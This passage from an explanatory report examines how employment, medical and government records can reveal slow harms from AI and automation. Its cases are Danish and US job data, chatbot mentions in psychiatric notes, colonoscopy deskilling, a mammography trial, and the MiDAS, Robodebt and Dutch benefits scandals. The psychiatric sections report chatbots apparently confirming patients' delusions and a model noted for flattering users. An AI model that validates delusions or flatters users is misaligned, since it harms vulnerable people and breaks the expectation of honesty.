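After ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours changed in line with non-users'. The same was true of daily users and of those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. The method could detect changes, since it found that by December 2024 users were working more hours than non-users in newly entered occupations, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may have helped people change occupation, or people in unfamiliar jobs may have had more reason to use them.

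The Danish registers show fewer young workers in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, much as in the United States. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in the exposed occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The question is whether the fall was larger at workplaces that had adopted AI.

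The share of early-career workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use. Even if the share had fallen by an extra third of a point at all of them, that would account for only 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, of the overall decline in the early-career share. Differences in adoption could therefore explain at most about a quarter of that decline.

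### Objections to comparing adopters with non-adopters

The Danish result may not settle the matter, because AI could also affect employment at firms that have not adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard list two ways this could happen. Firms may stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. Adopters may also grow by taking staff or customers from their competitors. If a bank's chatbot replaces an outside call centre, for example, the jobs disappear from a company that did not adopt AI.

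Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. In Denmark, adopters were slightly younger and more productive. If such firms were growing faster anyway, that growth could hide job losses caused by AI. This concern is somewhat reduced because firms' observable characteristics explained very little about which ones encouraged chatbots.

Some workers in the comparison group also used AI. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so every day. Where employers encouraged use but offered no training or special software, the figures were 76% and 18%. The gap in daily use was therefore 11 percentage points, so if job losses were proportional to daily use, comparing the two groups would capture only about three fifths (11/18) of the effect at workplaces that encouraged use.

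The survey included only people who held a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it left out graduates who never got such a job and workplaces that had closed by then. The payroll records partly make up for this because they include people who had already left the surveyed workplaces.

Humlum and Vestergaard give three reasons to doubt that large losses are occurring at non-adopters. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which would be unlikely if there were such losses. Among non-users, 99.5% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. They also show, in an economic model of the labour market, that adopters whose own employment has not changed should have little effect on others.

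These answers address competition between firms better than they address expectations. If firms froze hiring in anticipation of AI, the freeze would affect both adopters and non-adopters, so comparing them would show no difference. The people it kept out of work would not have been asked about their earnings. A stable share of total hours would not reveal a loss confined to the youngest workers either. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes, along with the wider economy, as possible causes of the Danish decline. If expectations about AI caused the decline, AI is responsible in a sense, though not through any firm's use of it.

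The definition of adoption also matters. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum counted American firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary, junior employment at these firms fell by 9–10% relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired less, while senior employment did not change. Firms that recruit specialists have probably gone further in adopting AI than those that only encourage staff to use chatbots, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reliably show who uses such a widely available tool.

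Occupational studies and adopter studies therefore have opposite weaknesses. An occupational comparison includes hiring freezes and jobs lost at suppliers, but it also includes the effects of everything else that happened to office work after 2022. An adopter comparison removes most of those other causes, but it also removes any effect of AI that reaches non-adopters. Researchers cannot combine the two approaches using ADP's data because the firms are anonymous, so there is no way to look up which ones use AI.

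### Labour-market institutions and timing

Differences in employment law are a poor explanation for the different results. Hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, so strict rules cannot be why Danish adopters kept their staff.

Norway has no clear gap for young workers, although its employment protection should give it a wider gap than the United States. Norway and Sweden protect existing employees more strongly than the United States does, and Swedish law favours those with the longest service. Such rules should push firms to adjust by hiring fewer newcomers, which would widen the gap. Consistent with this, Klein Teeselink and Carey, whom Hernæs and Kostøl cite, found across 39 countries that AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where protection was stricter.

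Slow adoption is not a convincing explanation either. A 2026 Microsoft report ranks Norway third in the world for AI use, and 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Kauhanen and Rouvinen attribute the Finnish result to structural and policy factors but do not test which ones matter.

The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. But the American gap was already 13 percentage points in 2024, measured by annual averages, so timing alone cannot explain the difference between the studies' results.

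### Monthly dashboards

Two public dashboards now repeat these comparisons every month, which makes them the closest thing to active surveillance of AI's effects on employment. The Canaries Dashboard, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm, follows 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Its June 2026 release, which used data up to April, showed that since ChatGPT's launch, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

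Hernæs and Kostøl run the Norwegian dashboard kiindeksen.no, which covers all private employers. Its headline "AI index" is employment growth since October 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, minus growth in the least exposed. With data to February 2026, growth was 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed, so the index was −0.2 percentage points. The dashboard also has separate series by age and for selected occupations.

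An index for all ages is a poor way to detect harm to beginners. In the American data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up about 7% of all employment and about 6% of employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 21-point difference in their growth would therefore lower total growth in those occupations by 1.3 points. The Norwegian index for all ages could stay close to zero through a similar decline, so detecting it would depend on the separate series for young workers.

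Both dashboards show trends without the fixed alarm threshold that vaccine monitoring uses, so readers have to decide whether a new low is a signal. Adding a threshold would be fairly easy, but choosing the expected level of employment would be harder, given how much the groups diverged before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first signal, the American gap, in August 2025, before the Canaries Dashboard began. That was about 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, a longer delay than the 13 months for rofecoxib but far shorter than the roughly 15 years for Chinese imports. The payroll data ran to July 2025, so waiting for records accounts for only about a month of the delay.

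Researchers could probably have detected the gap earlier. The relative fall for the most exposed fifth reached 18 percentage points after 43 months, or about 0.4 points a month if it grew evenly. Given the margin of error in the August 2026 study, a single test could detect a fall of about 7 points, which at that rate would have occurred after roughly 17 months, in spring 2024. A test designed to be repeated monthly would have needed somewhat longer. Much of the remaining delay arose because nobody was yet running the comparison, as with hydrochlorothiazide and skin cancer. The harm is still unconfirmed, and fresher data would not confirm it, because the dispute is about what caused the gap.

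## Health: what medical records show

Psychiatric notes can record both a patient's AI use and their mental health, because clinicians write down what patients tell them. Payroll records, by contrast, show employment outcomes but not exposure to AI. In 2026, teams in Denmark and the United States published studies that searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots. Hospitals also use AI themselves, for example to find growths in the bowel or to read mammograms. These uses are easier to study because hospitals know which examinations involved the software.

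### Chatbots in Danish psychiatric notes

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues at Aarhus University, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen, later looked for such cases in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people.

They included everyone who had contact with those services between September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and June 2025. That came to 53,974 patients, with a median age of 27, and about 10.7 million notes. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and a list of misspellings that ChatGPT had generated, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". Two team members separately read each matching note and judged whether chatbot use might be contributing to the patient's illness, then settled disagreements by discussion.

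| | Patients |
|---|---|
| All patients | 53,974 |
| A note contains one of the search terms | 126 |
| Use possibly harmful | 38 |
| Use possibly good for mental health | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

Delusions were the most common possible harm, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety each had fewer than five patients, and privacy rules kept the team from publishing exact numbers. Some notes described a chatbot that seemed to confirm a delusion, and others described patients using one to count calories or ask about methods of suicide. Patients in the constructive group used chatbots to understand their symptoms, or as a form of talk therapy or company.

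### Why the 38 patients do not give a rate or a cause

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about 7 patients per 10,000, but this is not the rate of harm among chatbot users. Most of the 53,974 may never have used a chatbot, and clinicians did not routinely ask about it. In an American survey from spring 2025, 10.3% of adults used generative AI at least daily. If the same share of the Danish patients did, about 5,600 of them were daily users, 44 times the number whose notes mention a chatbot. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* also describes a gap between psychiatric patients' chatbot use and what they disclose to clinicians.

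Using 38 out of 126 (30%) as the rate at which chatbots harm the patients who use them would be just as misleading, because psychiatrists are much more likely to record that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's belief that they were being followed than that it suggested a recipe. The search also missed notes that named only another product, such as Gemini or a companion app.

Mentions of chatbots increased during the study. Aarhus University's statement on the findings, *New research*, attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes. In it, Østergaard says that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". Under-recording makes it likely that more patients than the 38 had problems, but the notes cannot show how many more.

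The study cannot show that chatbots caused harm because it has no comparison group. A patient whose delusions grew worse while using ChatGPT might have become just as ill without it. The team also counted delusions about a chatbot as possible harm. People with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology, including radio and television, so someone who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them might have had a similar delusion about television instead.

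Østergaard's team states these limits plainly, but at least one account of the study omits them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the organisation's automated incident monitor, cites the study and classifies it as an incident in which chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". An analyst who counted such entries would be treating a possible harm as an established one.

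Østergaard nevertheless thinks there is enough evidence to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. Doctors often give such advice before anyone has proved a cause, and it is reasonable here if the harm can be severe. But avoiding chatbots could also mean losing some benefit, since the 32 patients seemed to use them constructively.

### A larger American search

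Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined patient records after seeing more patients with delusions about AI. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the team classified 28 of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. The term is not an established diagnosis, and nobody has clinically validated the team's rating system.

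Unlike the Danish team, Bergson and colleagues distinguished having delusions about AI from using a chatbot. Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Including the last group would have doubled the number of patients counted as harmed, from 28 to 56.

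The 28 cases amount to 1.3 per 10,000 patients, compared with 7 per 10,000 in Denmark. Much of the difference arises because the Danish figure also includes eating disorders, self-harm and other problems. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions gives 2 per 10,000. All these rates depend on what clinicians happened to write down.

The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the Vanderbilt cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. About 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says this is because people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot.

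Chatbot use could be common in first episodes of psychosis even if chatbots do no harm, because early psychosis may lead people to ask a chatbot about their strange experiences. This is confounding by indication, which also affects studies of antidepressants and suicide attempts. People in a first episode may also be younger, and their doctors may question them more thoroughly, both of which could increase the chatbot use that appears in their records.

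Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which the team notes was known for flattering its users. That period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, so 16 cases would have fallen in it if they were spread evenly. But chatbot use also grew enormously over those months, as did press coverage of AI psychosis. The timing is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models.

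Clinicians' impressions differ between hospitals. Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'* (2026) reports that John Torous, who treats psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected many patients with "AI psychosis" after reading the news, but they never came. If one or two patients in 10,000 are affected, a single clinic could easily see none.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health, or from their families and friends. Hospital admission, job loss, financial loss and relationship breakdown were common among them. The accounts include consequences that a psychiatric note may leave out, but like other spontaneous reports, they do not show how often chatbot users are harmed.

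### Surveys of chatbot use and depression

Searches of medical records start with patients who are already ill, but surveys can compare AI users with non-users in the general population. One research team has made this comparison in two ways and got different results.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, asked 20,847 people about their AI use and depressive symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for social and demographic differences, people who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Because the survey measured both at the same time, it could not show whether the AI use or the symptoms came first.

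*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used repeated surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. It compared people who used AI several times a week with people who used it less, and later measured their depressive symptoms on a scale from 0 to 27. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so there was no sign that AI had made them more depressed.

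This result fits the explanation that people who are already depressed use AI more, but the evidence is weak. Only 16% of the original 19,099 participants answered again. If people who became depressed were less likely to return, the study would have missed the harm. The follow-up lasted about half a year at most, too short to detect most slow harms. Severe harm to a few people can also have little effect on the average. If AI raised the depression scores of one in 50 frequent users by ten points and did not affect the others, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, well within the confidence interval.

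Selection can also make a product look beneficial. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, with registered users who were inactive. Active users reported better results on acute care, chronic illness and work. But people who are too ill or disorganised to keep using an app may also end up in hospital more often. The study warns against treating the results as causal and recommends research based on insurance claims.

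### What a linked cohort would add

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used linked records to compare hospital admissions or diagnoses between chatbot users and non-users. Such a study could estimate relative risk, and dated records of use would help show whether chatbot use came before the illness.

Psychosis is common enough to study with medical records, but only in a large population. In Ontario, about one person in 1,000 received a new diagnosis of a psychotic disorder in 2023. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a relative risk of 1.5 would require following about 29,000 users for a year, and detecting one of 1.1 would require about 640,000.

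Hospitals can start by asking every patient about chatbot use, so that the data don't depend on which patients a clinician thinks to ask. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), Diel, Weber and colleagues collected such data from consecutive outpatients at a German university hospital over six months. If hospitals recorded the answers in a standard field, later studies could link them to admissions, although these studies would cover only people who were already ill when asked.

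Chat logs could help establish the order of events in a person's illness. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from UCSF, describes a joint study with Stanford that uses patients' conversations for this purpose. Because the messages are dated, researchers may be able to see whether a patient already had a delusion when the chatbot first responded to it. They would still not know how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

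Comparing diagnoses before and after ChatGPT's release would be unreliable, although it would require no usage data. 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* describes the Ontario study behind the figure above, which followed 12.2 million people in linked health records. New diagnoses rose from 62.5 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 99.7 in 2023, according to HealthDay's *Millennials, Gen Z Suffering Increased Rates of Psychosis, Schizophrenia*. The rate grew about 1.8% a year, and nearly all of that growth came before chatbots were in wide use. If the trend continued, the rate would be more than 5% higher in 2026 than in 2023, and a before-and-after comparison would count that increase as an effect of AI.

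A rise caused by chatbots could go unnoticed just as easily. At Ontario's rate, the Central Denmark Region would have about 650 new diagnoses of psychosis a year, with chance variation of about 25 either way. The Danish study found 11 patients with delusions, or about four a year. Even if the true number were five times that and every case were new, the increase of about 20 a year would be within the chance variation.

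### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

AI in hospitals is easier to study because someone switches it on for a particular examination. A log such as MedLog can record its use automatically, but an ordinary procedure record may be enough. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, for example, compared 12,214 colonoscopies with AI to 5,390 without. The software marks possible polyps, or growths on the bowel wall, in the camera image. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. They did not find advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, more often with AI.

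Doctors who get used to AI in colonoscopy may become worse at finding adenomas without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Margaret Zhou, 2025) explains that after the introduction, the examination date determined whether the doctor used AI. Doctors therefore did not choose to leave it off for particular patients.

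| Period | AI used | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall in adenoma detection without AI, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients and would have found them in 184 at the old rate.

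The main weakness is that every centre in the study introduced AI. This rules out a difference-in-differences comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion* mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The second period also included Poland's Omicron wave of Covid-19, which may have affected who came for a colonoscopy.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also doubts that AI alone caused the fall. One alternative explanation is that a heavier workload left doctors more hurried or tired. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after, including those done without AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

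Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the old rate of 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, the lower rate suggests that patients had fewer adenomas that winter or that doctors were under more pressure. Doctors could also have become less attentive, with the software only partly making up for it. Repeating the study at centres without AI would help to separate these explanations.

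If using AI does make doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials of the software may have exaggerated its benefits. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, points out in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that doctors in those trials worked both with and without AI. Regular use could have lowered their performance in the unassisted group, making AI look better by comparison.

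By contrast, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". The fall in Poland therefore needs confirmation, ideally from registers that follow the same doctors for years. Norway already has a suitable register, Gastronet, which records how often doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses this measure as a substitute for the adenoma rate.

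In a large Californian study published in 2014, Corley and colleagues linked 314,872 colonoscopies to later cancer records. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer in the following years. If that relationship held, a lasting six-point fall in the detection rate would raise patients' risk by about 20%. The Californian records contained 712 such cancers, or 2.3 per 1,000 colonoscopies. At that rate, one or two cancers would be expected among the 648 Polish patients, too few to reveal such a rise. To detect it reliably, an analyst would need to follow about 73,000 patients for up to ten years.

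### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to help read mammograms and followed patients long enough to count missed cancers. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this usual method or to one in which software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI-assisted method reduced the number of readings by 44%.

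The danger was that one radiologist with software would miss cancers that two radiologists would have found. Those cancers would be found later, when a woman noticed a lump between a clear screening and her next one. Doctors call them interval cancers. Gommers, Lång and colleagues counted them over two years of follow-up and published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Usual reading |
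|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The relative risk of an interval cancer was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse, and the result met that standard. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

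AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been early cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case that screening should find fewer cancers in the AI group. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those would be a harm. Results from later screenings are needed to distinguish between these explanations.

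MASAI did not test whether radiologists get worse at reading mammograms without AI. Mori's point about the colonoscopy trials also applies to any screening trial in which the same radiologists read for both groups, since a loss of skill would affect the comparison group too. MASAI's results came nearly five years after the first women joined, so they apply to an old version of the software.

### Why clinical AI is easier to study than chatbots

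| | Patients' own use of chatbots | AI that clinicians use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Occasional mentions in notes | A record for each examination |
| Outcome coding | Codes for psychosis or depression, but none for a chatbot's part in it | Laboratory-confirmed adenomas and cancers |
| Delay | Unknown, perhaps days to years | Months for detection rates, two years for interval breast cancers, up to ten years for bowel cancers |
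| Comparison group | None in the Danish notes; other patients with AI-related notes at Vanderbilt | Earlier patients in Poland, randomly assigned women in Sweden |

Hospitals have these advantages because they decide who is exposed and already keep the records of what happens to the patients.

The outcome is also clearer in screening, because a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma without knowing whether the doctor used AI. In the psychiatric studies, the same note contained both the report of chatbot use and the suspicion that it had done harm, so a clinician who had read about AI psychosis could influence both.

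### Harms shown, ruled out and unmeasured

None of these studies has proved that AI caused a slow harm to patients. The psychiatric notes make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, and the Polish study gives a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI. The evidence for a smaller harm is better. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. According to the review, the extra removals may mean unnecessary procedures, laboratory costs and anxiety without preventing any cancer.

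MASAI provides the clearest evidence against a harm. Its results make it unlikely that using AI as the trial did increases interval breast cancers by more than about 18%. This finding may not hold for a programme that removes radiologists entirely or uses different software. The repeated surveys make a large average effect on depression over a few months unlikely, but they provide little evidence about vulnerable people or long-term use.

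Researchers have not yet measured whether chatbot users have more psychiatric admissions, suicides or new diagnoses than similar non-users. They also do not know how AI in colonoscopy affects how many people get bowel cancer or die from it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large studies such as ACCEPT, the trial in which the Polish centres took part, for evidence on both outcomes.

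## Automated decisions: what government records show

When a benefits agency uses software to score a claim, it usually records the claimant, the date and its decision, so its records already show who was exposed to the software and when. The agency also has records of claimants the software did not flag and of claimants from before it adopted the software, which an analyst can use as comparison groups.

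Stored scores also let researchers compare claimants just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose an agency investigates everyone who scores 80 or more out of 100. Claimants who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike in income, health and family life, but only those who score 80 face an investigation. If the eviction rate over the next three years jumps between 79 and 80, the investigations are the likely cause. This method requires the agency to keep the scores of people it did not investigate, and the result may not hold for claimants far from the cut-off.

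These files show that an agency stopped a payment, but not whether it was right to do so. An analyst has to look for indirect signs of error or harm, and each of them can mislead.

| Pattern | Can appear without extra harm if | Can miss a harm if |
|---|---|---|
| More successful appeals | A charity starts helping people appeal | Claimants never see or understand the letter |
| A jump in debts or refusals at launch | The program clears a backlog or catches real fraud | The agency phases the program in over years |
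| A wider gap between groups | Offices serving different groups change at different times | Every group suffers equally |
| More debt, eviction or illness later | The program selects people already in trouble | The harm appears after follow-up ends |

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS could stop payment, send a questionnaire and record an overpayment with fraud penalties, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). The system applied simple rules written by programmers and did not use machine learning.

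MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the findings the state had checked by December 2016 were wrong. That check covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. Staff had played some part in the remaining cases, and a smaller share of those were wrong. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

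In 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned all their wages in January and claimed benefits in March therefore appeared to have worked in March without declaring it. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do, so a reversal does not always mean that the claimant was honest.

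Appeal results were an early sign of the problem. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Poor notices can keep the number of successful appeals low even when most findings are wrong. If 1,000 people receive a fraud finding, 930 of the findings are wrong and only 50 people appeal, about 46 appeals may succeed. That is under 5% of all findings but 92% of appeals.

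Claimants and their lawyers exposed the errors, and in April 2015, 18 months after launch, they sued in federal court. The agency ended automatic fraud decisions that August.

A small audit could have found the problem within weeks. If the error rates from the two reviews applied to all the cases, about two thirds of the findings were wrong. An auditor who checked 20 findings at random would have expected about 13 errors, and the chance of finding fewer than five was below one in 10,000. The audit would have needed wage records for those 20 people but no register.

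### Robodebt and the count of deaths

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, made the same averaging error on a larger scale. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided a year's income by 26. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. This was also simple automation, using arithmetic that anyone could do on paper.

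Recipients and journalists made the problem public around the start of 2017, a few months after the government began sending letters in large numbers. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not contest the rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not learn of them. In November 2019 the Federal Court found that averaging was not enough to establish a debt, as the Australian Senate recounts in its history of the inquiry that followed. The scheme closed in May 2020, about three years after the harm became public, which is similar to the median delay between the first report of harm and withdrawal for modern drugs.

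Government records can't show how many deaths Robodebt caused, because the agency did not record causes of death. McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* traces that figure, which many people have repeated on social media, to a government answer to a senator. Between July 2016 and October 2018, the department sent 925,000 letters asking people to explain a difference in their income, and 2,030 of the recipients died. Of the people who then received a debt notice, 812 died.

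The count of 2,030 deaths includes everyone who died for any reason after receiving a letter. If each letter went to a different person and the department sent them at an even rate, the count covers an average of 14 months after each letter, or about 1.08 million person-years in total. That gives a death rate of about 1.9 per 1,000 a year, close to the usual rate for Australians in their late forties. Recipients may have been younger than that, but people on benefits also tend to have worse health. Nobody can tell whether 2,030 is high, low or normal without the death rate of similar people who got no letter.

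Thirty deaths caused by the scheme would also not stand out in the total, because a count of this size typically varies by about 45 either way. Two mothers told the royal commission on Robodebt about the scheme's role in their sons' suicides, and the commission was confident that there had been others. Jane Pirkis, a suicide researcher whom McCutchan quotes, also did not doubt that the scheme had led to some suicides.

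A better study would link the letters to causes of death and count only suicides. Pirkis estimated that Australia had about 6,500 suicides over the period. At the national rate, about 120 recipients would have died by suicide. The study could reliably detect an increase of about a quarter, or 30 deaths, but not one much smaller. It could compare recipients with people whose records showed the same kind of mismatch but who had not yet received a letter. The Australian Bureau of Statistics already links welfare, tax and death records for research.

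### Dutch childcare benefits and child protection

In the Netherlands, parents can claim a benefit towards childcare costs. From about 2005 the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over minor faults such as a missing signature, and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Software was only part of the cause. From 2013 a machine-learning model helped choose which applications staff would check, but officials applied the all-or-nothing rule, and many families came under suspicion through group investigations that did not depend on the model.

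Parents complained for years. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and reports by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws turned the matter into a national scandal from autumn 2018. The Irish Times' *Dutch scandal over families wrongly accused of benefit fraud deepens* credits the MP Pieter Omtzigt's persistence with making it public. The government resigned in January 2021.

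Some parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal had also lost their children to care. In *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), the statistics office, CBS, tested whether the scandal was responsible. CBS measured child-protection orders, which place a family under court supervision or end the parents' authority. There were too few removals from home to study separately.

The compensation agency's list contained more than 25,000 affected parents, but only about 7,500 had a date for the first wrongful decision, because staff had to read the whole file to establish it. CBS needed that date to separate child-protection orders made before the harm from those made after it. It also needed child-protection data for the year before that date and the three years after, which limited the study to parents affected from 2012 to 2018 and left about 4,100 families.

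CBS matched each affected family to an unaffected family that had claimed the same benefit. The two families had the same number of children, country of origin and year of entry into the study. They also had similar propensity scores, based on income, education, mental health care, unpaid health insurance and other characteristics. CBS measured these characteristics in the year before the first wrongful decision, so the scandal could not have changed them.

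| Families | With an order in the following three years |
|---|---|
| Affected | About 4% |
| Matched, unaffected | About 4% |
| All unaffected claimants (1.2 million) | About 1% |

Comparing affected families with all claimants would have given a relative risk of 4. But affected families already had more orders the year before, at about 3% compared with less than 1%. Many were single parents on low incomes, and matching removed the whole difference.

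CBS first announced that the scandal had not increased the chance of an order. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*, CBS changed the headline in January 2023 to say that it had found no evidence of more orders on average. The correction was justified because the scandal could have led to orders in about 35 extra families without the study detecting the increase. With 4,100 families in each group, a difference of zero has a margin of error of about 0.85 percentage points.

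Other features of the study could also have hidden an effect. CBS did not know how much each family owed, so it could not distinguish a debt of €1,500 from one of €50,000. The three-year period began at the first wrongful decision, but some parents may have spent years appealing before they had to pay, and a removal after that could fall outside the period. The matched group may also have included affected parents who had not yet come forward.

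By contrast, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a commission of inquiry, concluded in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had contributed to a child's removal in almost all the families the commission interviewed. It held formal interviews with 35 children and 64 parents, who described how debt led to stress, lost jobs and conflict at home. These accounts cannot be used to estimate how often the scandal contributed to removals, and the commission had no comparison group.

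Both findings can be right about the families they cover. But if the scandal had caused most of the orders among the 4,100 families, far fewer than 4% of the matched families should have received one. The commission's finding therefore probably does not apply to every affected family that received an order. It may still apply to families who agreed to a removal under pressure, because CBS counted only court orders.

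The number of children removed from their homes is uncertain. CBS counted 2,090 removed between January 2015 and June 2022, while the justice ministry's lists contain 3,532. The ministry's lists do not give the date of removal, so some children may have been removed before the tax authority made any mistake.

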